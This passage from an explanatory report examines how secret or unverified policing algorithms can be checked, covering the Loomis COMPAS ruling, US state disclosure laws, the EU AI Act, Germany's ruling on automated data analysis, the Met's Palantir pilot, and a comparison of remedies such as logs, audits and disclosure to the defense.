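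A defendant who knows about the flag can ask for more information about it. Prosecutors must disclose evidence that favors the defense if it could affect the outcome, and federal rules also cover documents material to preparing a defense. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to disclose details of a facial recognition search, including the software's error rates. But a judge may consider a travel-pattern flag irrelevant if the officer gives a broken taillight as the reason for the stop, and the agency can still claim that its methods are confidential. *Reasonably Suspicious Algorithms* warns that algorithms could weaken the reasonable suspicion standard most at the border, where people already have less constitutional protection.

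### The secret score in Loomis

The best-known American ruling on a secret formula concerns a prison sentence, but it shows how judges handle a score they can't examine. Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and using a car without the owner's consent. The judge received a COMPAS report with three scores, all showing a high risk of further crime. The judge cited the scores among other reasons for refusing probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

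Loomis appealed, partly because Northpointe, which owned COMPAS, would not disclose how the tool weighted the factors. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence without dissent in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The court reasoned that Loomis had the same report as the judge and could check the 21 questions and answers listed in it, such as how often police had arrested him. He could also argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong.

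This let Loomis check some of the inputs but not how they determined his scores. If the report had listed 12 arrests when the true number was 11, he could have corrected the error but couldn't have found out whether the correction would change his scores.

The secrecy also kept the justices from establishing how COMPAS used gender. Loomis claimed that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state claimed that it only compared each man with other men. The court still decided that using gender made the scores more accurate.

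There was little evidence about the output either. Wisconsin had not tested COMPAS on its own population. The state cited a summary of studies in which the tool's predictive validity ranged from 0.50 to 0.73. If those figures are AUCs, as they appear to be, the lowest means the tool predicted no better than guessing.

The court did restrict how the scores are used. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing the scores must include warnings that the method is secret, that it describes groups rather than individuals, that it may rate minority offenders too high, that nobody has validated it for Wisconsin, and that its designers didn't intend it for sentencing. These warnings give a judge reason to be careful, but no way to determine whether a particular score is too high or by how much.

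Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. That distinction is hard to enforce, because a judge can nearly always list other reasons and may not know how much the score mattered. The trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without the score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that lawyers for both sides had few answers when the court asked how COMPAS worked. She said the court "needed all the help it could get", yet it had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe.

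Freeman (2016) argues in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court failed to protect Loomis's right to due process. The criticism seems fair regarding the path, since the court could have ordered disclosure to an expert under a confidentiality order. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

### State and city rules

Some states have gone further than Wisconsin. A 2019 Idaho law lets the public inspect the data and documents behind the risk scores used to decide on release before trial. It also lets defendants review how their own scores were calculated, and bars companies from using trade secrecy to stop them. The law doesn't cover scores used for other decisions. Washington and Maryland require disclosure to defendants when police have used facial recognition. Since January 2026, California has required police to say when AI helped write a report and to keep the first draft.

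A 2020 law requires New York City's police to publish a policy for each of their surveillance technologies and provides for yearly audits. The policies describe what a tool is for and who may use it, but not how often its results are right. None of these laws requires police to tell a driver that a travel-pattern flag led to a stop. *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (Watford, 2026) reports that state legislatures and police departments are still writing rules for AI, and that some departments rely on internal policies or guidance for a particular vendor's product.

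### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has banned the use of AI to predict solely from profiling or personality traits whether a person will commit a crime since February 2, 2025. Profiling means automatically evaluating someone from personal data, such as age, address and debts. The ban doesn't cover a system that helps a human assess someone's involvement in a crime when the assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts.

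A program that scores everyone in a city from such data would therefore be illegal. If a witness saw a man at the scene, police could use a program to help assess his involvement. The European Commission's guidelines confirm that the ban generally does not cover forecasts about places, even though officers who follow these forecasts will end up stopping people.

The Act classes other police systems as high-risk, including those that assess a person's likelihood of offending partly from profiling, and those that profile people during an investigation. Forecasts of where crime will occur are not on that list either. The Commission's 2021 draft also listed crime analytics systems, which search large datasets about people for unknown patterns or hidden relationships. This category would have covered much of the technology in this field, but lawmakers removed it. A tool that searches for patterns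 now counts as high-risk only if it fits another category, such as profiling.

Companies that supply high-risk systems must check the quality of their training data, document how the system works, state its accuracy and make it keep logs automatically. Police must assign trained people to oversee the system and keep the logs for at least six months. Most public bodies must also assess how a system could affect people's rights before they first use it. These rules address all three checks, but they mostly help regulators. Police systems are listed in a part of the EU's register that the public can't see.

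The Act originally applied these duties from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as policing, so they may not yet bind a police force. Under the original text, public authorities have until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

People also have a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, but the right doesn't extend to the model's formula. A police force might answer with a post-hoc explanation that misdescribes the model. Other laws can restrict the right, for example to protect an investigation, and people can't use it if they don't know about the decision.

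A 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice shows how trade secrecy claims could be handled under such a right. An Austrian woman was refused a phone contract because of an automated credit score. The court ruled that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the credit-scoring company had used her data, and that a court or regulator must weigh any claim of trade secrecy. The case applied general data protection law, but criminal investigations come under a separate EU directive with wider exceptions.

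### The German ruling

Germany's Constitutional Court has addressed an earlier step, the police decision to run an analysis. In February 2023 it ruled on laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg that let police analyze joined databases automatically. Hesse was already doing so with Palantir software.

The court accepted that such analysis can be lawful, but held that it is a separate intrusion on privacy, even if police collected every record legally, because it can produce new knowledge about people. Police need stronger grounds as the amount of data and the power of the method increase. For the most intrusive analysis, they need specific signs of a danger to something especially important, such as a person's life. The two laws set almost no limits on data or methods, so a witness or a crime victim could end up in the results. The judges also warned that people may be unable to trace how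 self-learning systems reach their results.

Hamburg's provision became void immediately, while Hesse had until the end of September 2023 to rewrite its law and did so. The software continued to spread after the ruling, with Bavaria passing its own law in 2024 and Baden-Württemberg following in 2025. The civil rights group GFF challenged the Bavarian law in July 2025, arguing that it still exposes too many people who have done nothing to attract suspicion.

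The ruling can reduce the number of people an error affects, but it does little to help anyone find the error, because police can have excellent grounds for a search that returns the wrong man.

### The British covenant and the Met's pilot

British police chiefs adopted a covenant on AI in 2023 with six principles: lawful, transparent, explainable, responsible, accountable and robust. As Judd and colleagues describe it, "explainable" means that a system can show how it reached an output and what the user can learn from that output. "Transparent" means that outside experts can examine, understand and test the system. Together, these principles would let experts check how the system reached an output and, to some extent, test the output itself. But the covenant is guidance, and a defendant can't rely on it to force disclosure.

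All 43 police forces in England and Wales also signed up in 2023 to a standard for publishing details of their algorithms. A campaigner from the rights group Liberty told the London Assembly on December 2, 2026, that adoption was very low and that freedom-of-information requests weren't producing enough information (Jaffer, 2026, *Low public trust in Met police AI*).

The Met's recent work with Palantir shows that an impact assessment can reveal a lot but may lead to little change. The pilot combines internal records to look for misconduct by officers and staff. It doesn't analyze crime, but the force wanted to extend the approach to intelligence analysis in criminal investigations. HR Grapevine's *'Automated suspicion'* (2026) reports that the Met acknowledged the pilot in February 2026, having earlier declined to say whether it used Palantir's software.

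British law requires an assessment of this kind when using personal data is likely to pose a high risk. Computer Weekly's *Met Palantir pilot* (2026) examined the Met's assessment in June. The pilot processed data on more than 50,000 people, including health information and criminal offense data. In the assessment, the Met acknowledged that it was sharing more data than was strictly necessary and using data for purposes it hadn't originally specified. There was no logging of who had accessed the data and no documentation of how it flowed between systems. In mid-March, two months after the pilot's original end date, the system still wasn't ready to test, although the Met kept adding data.

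The Met's data protection officer had asked whether Palantir would keep the data afterward or train models on it. The force declined to go into that level of detail when Computer Weekly put further questions to it, including what would happen to the data. A Home Office minister was asked in Parliament whether anyone had updated and reapproved the assessment. The minister replied that forces are operationally independent and that the department doesn't review their assessments or hold the information, according to Parallel Parliament's *Metropolitan Police* (2026).

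In May, the mayor's policing office blocked the larger contract, worth £50 million. It found a "clear and serious breach" of procurement rules because the Met had seriously considered only one supplier, according to the London Assembly's *Questions over “clear and serious breach” of procurement rules* (2026). This was the most effective intervention in the episode, but it did not address whether the software's results were right.

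The Met's deputy commissioner made the case for speed in a public reply, *Unified Operational Analytics Procurement* (Jukes, 2026). The force had a £30 million budget gap that year and expected one of £125 million the next. Searching for about 50 people across 50 intelligence reports could take ten staff eight hours, and the new system would let one person do it in an hour. It could also cut the time to analyse a seized phone from 48 hours to two, which would shorten backlogs in cases of violence against women. Without the contract, Jukes wrote, the force would have to cut about 500 jobs in frontline services.

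These are serious benefits, because delay also harms a victim waiting for police to examine a phone. But people spend the 80 hours of staff time reading reports. In the one-hour version, software ranks the results by risk and a person concentrates on the highest-ranked ones, so the saving depends on the ranking being good. Jukes gives no error rate for it. The letter also says the pilot found 7,000 anomalies that "may indicate error or manipulation". It describes some cases of serious misconduct, but doesn't say how many of the 7,000 turned out to have innocent explanations.

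The policing office later let the Met continue the pilot for 12 months while it ran an open competition, according to Police Professional's *MOPAC grants MPS a 12-month extension to Palantir pilot* (2026). In December, the head of Palantir's British business told the Assembly that the pilot was still running and still concerned integrity within the Met. Police plan to share far more data nationally, which makes it more urgent to decide who checks such systems.

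### What each remedy makes it possible to check

| Remedy | Inputs | Path | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Yes, if they save the source records | Partly, by letting someone rerun the model | Only when combined with later outcomes |
| Impact assessment | Types of data, not individual records | Usually only a description | Only if it includes a test |
| Outside audit | Yes, on a sample | Yes, with access to the model | Yes, within the limits of police records |
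| Published precision | No | No | Yes, as an average |
| Disclosure to the defense | Yes, for one case | Sometimes, through an expert | Partly, through past error rates |

Logs should come first because the other measures depend on them. British police must already log when staff consult, alter, disclose or combine personal data for law enforcement, although a 2025 act removes the duty to record why they looked something up or passed it on. Such a log can expose an officer who looks up a neighbor. Checking a flag would also require saving the score, the model version and the records as they stood that day. The technology is available, since Palantir advertises audit and data-provenance functions in the same document in which it claims trade secrecy.

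An impact assessment is useful before a purchase, when a police force can still decide not to buy. It tends to focus on privacy and risks to the project. Liberty Investigates reported that Bedfordshire Police's assessment for its Palantir platform identified public resistance and data breaches as possible drawbacks. A force could address both and still mistakenly link one man's arrests to another man's record.

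An outside audit is the only remedy in the table that can cover all three checks, and it is compatible with most claims of secrecy because the auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement. A small sample can be enough. If an auditor traces 200 randomly chosen flags back to the original reports and finds that 20 rest on wrong records, the true share of such flags is probably between 6% and 15%. That estimate is precise enough to justify fixing the force's record linkage before buying a better model. But the auditor has to choose the sample, or the force can select its best cases, and the auditor must also be free to publish the result.

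Publishing precision would take little work once the logs exist, and would reveal almost nothing about methods. But the figure wouldn't show which flags were wrong, and police could inflate it by counting arrests as successes.

Disclosure to the defense helps catch mistakes in individual cases, where the other remedies are weakest, and the defendant has the strongest incentive to find them. The man with the crowbar would know at once that the three arrests weren't his. But most American defendants plead guilty, often before their lawyers have seen all the evidence. A driver whom police search and release has no criminal case in which to request disclosure, which is why Schott had to file his own lawsuit.
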